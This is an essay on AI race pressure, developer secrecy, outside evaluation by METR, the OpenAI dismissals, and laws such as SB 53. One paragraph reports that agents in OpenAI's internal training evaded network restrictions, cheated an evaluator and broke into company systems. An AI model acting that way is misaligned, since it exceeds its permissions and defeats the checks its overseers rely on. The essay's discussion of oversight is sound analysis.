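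Critics think the race has become a reason to avoid safety rules altogether. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national security gained from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight could prevent. Abiri cites OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the proposal, which Congress didn't pass, said the US would lose the race to China without it.

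Abiri argues that giving up rules to keep a lead makes sense only if leads last, rules slow developers down a lot, and going faster without rules makes the country safer overall. Abiri denies all three. Leads do fade within months, but a government that expects a decisive breakthrough soon may think a few months are enough. Abiri's argument against the third condition is stronger, because if an unsafe AI can harm its own country, winning the race with one is a poor way to protect that country.

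Abiri also cites companies that say good governance makes their work more efficient, and the car industry, which survived environmental standards. Neither example shows that a 60-day wait would leave an AI developer no worse off.

A company's willingness to give up part of its lead is better evidence of its motives than its reasons for wanting one. If it never expects to be far enough ahead to slow down, it isn't using its lead for safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a test that outsiders could apply. A company should publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one, name the people who can stop a project, and say whether they have ever done so. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay are two numbers of this kind, though both are small.

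### What secrecy hides from outsiders

A developer has to keep secrets to stay ahead, but outsiders need to see those secrets to check on it. METR ran into this problem when it assessed Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

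METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence shows. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain about how to interpret that evidence, so outside experts might have read it differently.

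Redactions mattered much less a few months earlier, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Beyond any redactions the report disclosed, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment covered how Anthropic speeds up its research, which a rival would want to know. Outsiders will probably find that subject the hardest to check, even though it is where a fast-moving leader most needs outside scrutiny.

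Anthropic's August risk report shows why it helps to have someone read the private version. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but Brinsa reports that the private one added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version wasn't false, but the doubts it left out mattered because the figure helped decide whether the company had reached a warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low.

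In late November, the House of Commons committee on business and science sought the missing evidence by requesting the full METR report. On 4 December, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The same day, in a reply with the same title (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

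The danger of helping competitors is a good reason for Anthropic not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to refuse Byrne's request, since the committee has offered to read it in private. Each extra reader does make a leak more likely, and politicians may lack the security to protect the material from spies. A government institute with technical staff might be a safer choice. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

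Developers can miss serious problems in their own systems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July. Outside evaluators might have spotted the problem sooner, but they could only have warned OpenAI. Evaluators generally have no power to stop a company's work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out.

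### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who talk to outside evaluators may have to choose between protecting their company's secrets and supporting its safety. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

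The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who gives an evaluator more than the company approved may break a rule and still help the evaluator do its work. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed. Fair or not, it may lead other employees to tell evaluators less, because saying less is safest for their careers when they aren't sure what they can share.

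### Laws on disclosing internal models

Most early AI rules covered products, but a leader that withholds its best model may face its greatest risks before it sells anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

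These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

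SB 53 protects trade secrets too. A company can redact them from the documents it has to publish, as long as it explains in general terms what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The law would therefore not have forced Anthropic to publish the evidence that METR saw. Under the law, officials learn something about withheld models, but mostly from the developer's own summaries.

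The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research and development before then. A developer that used a model only for its own research could avoid many of the Act's duties until it began selling the model or a product that relied on it.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee in Korbak's position would have clearer protection for calling the attorney general than for speaking frankly to an evaluator the company had invited in. Amodei's proposal to require evaluators inside every frontier company would work better if the law also protected the staff who talk to them.

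Government secrecy could make this even harder. If officials classified a state-backed developer's research, evaluators would need security clearance, and an employee who told them more than they were cleared to know could be imprisoned, not just fired.
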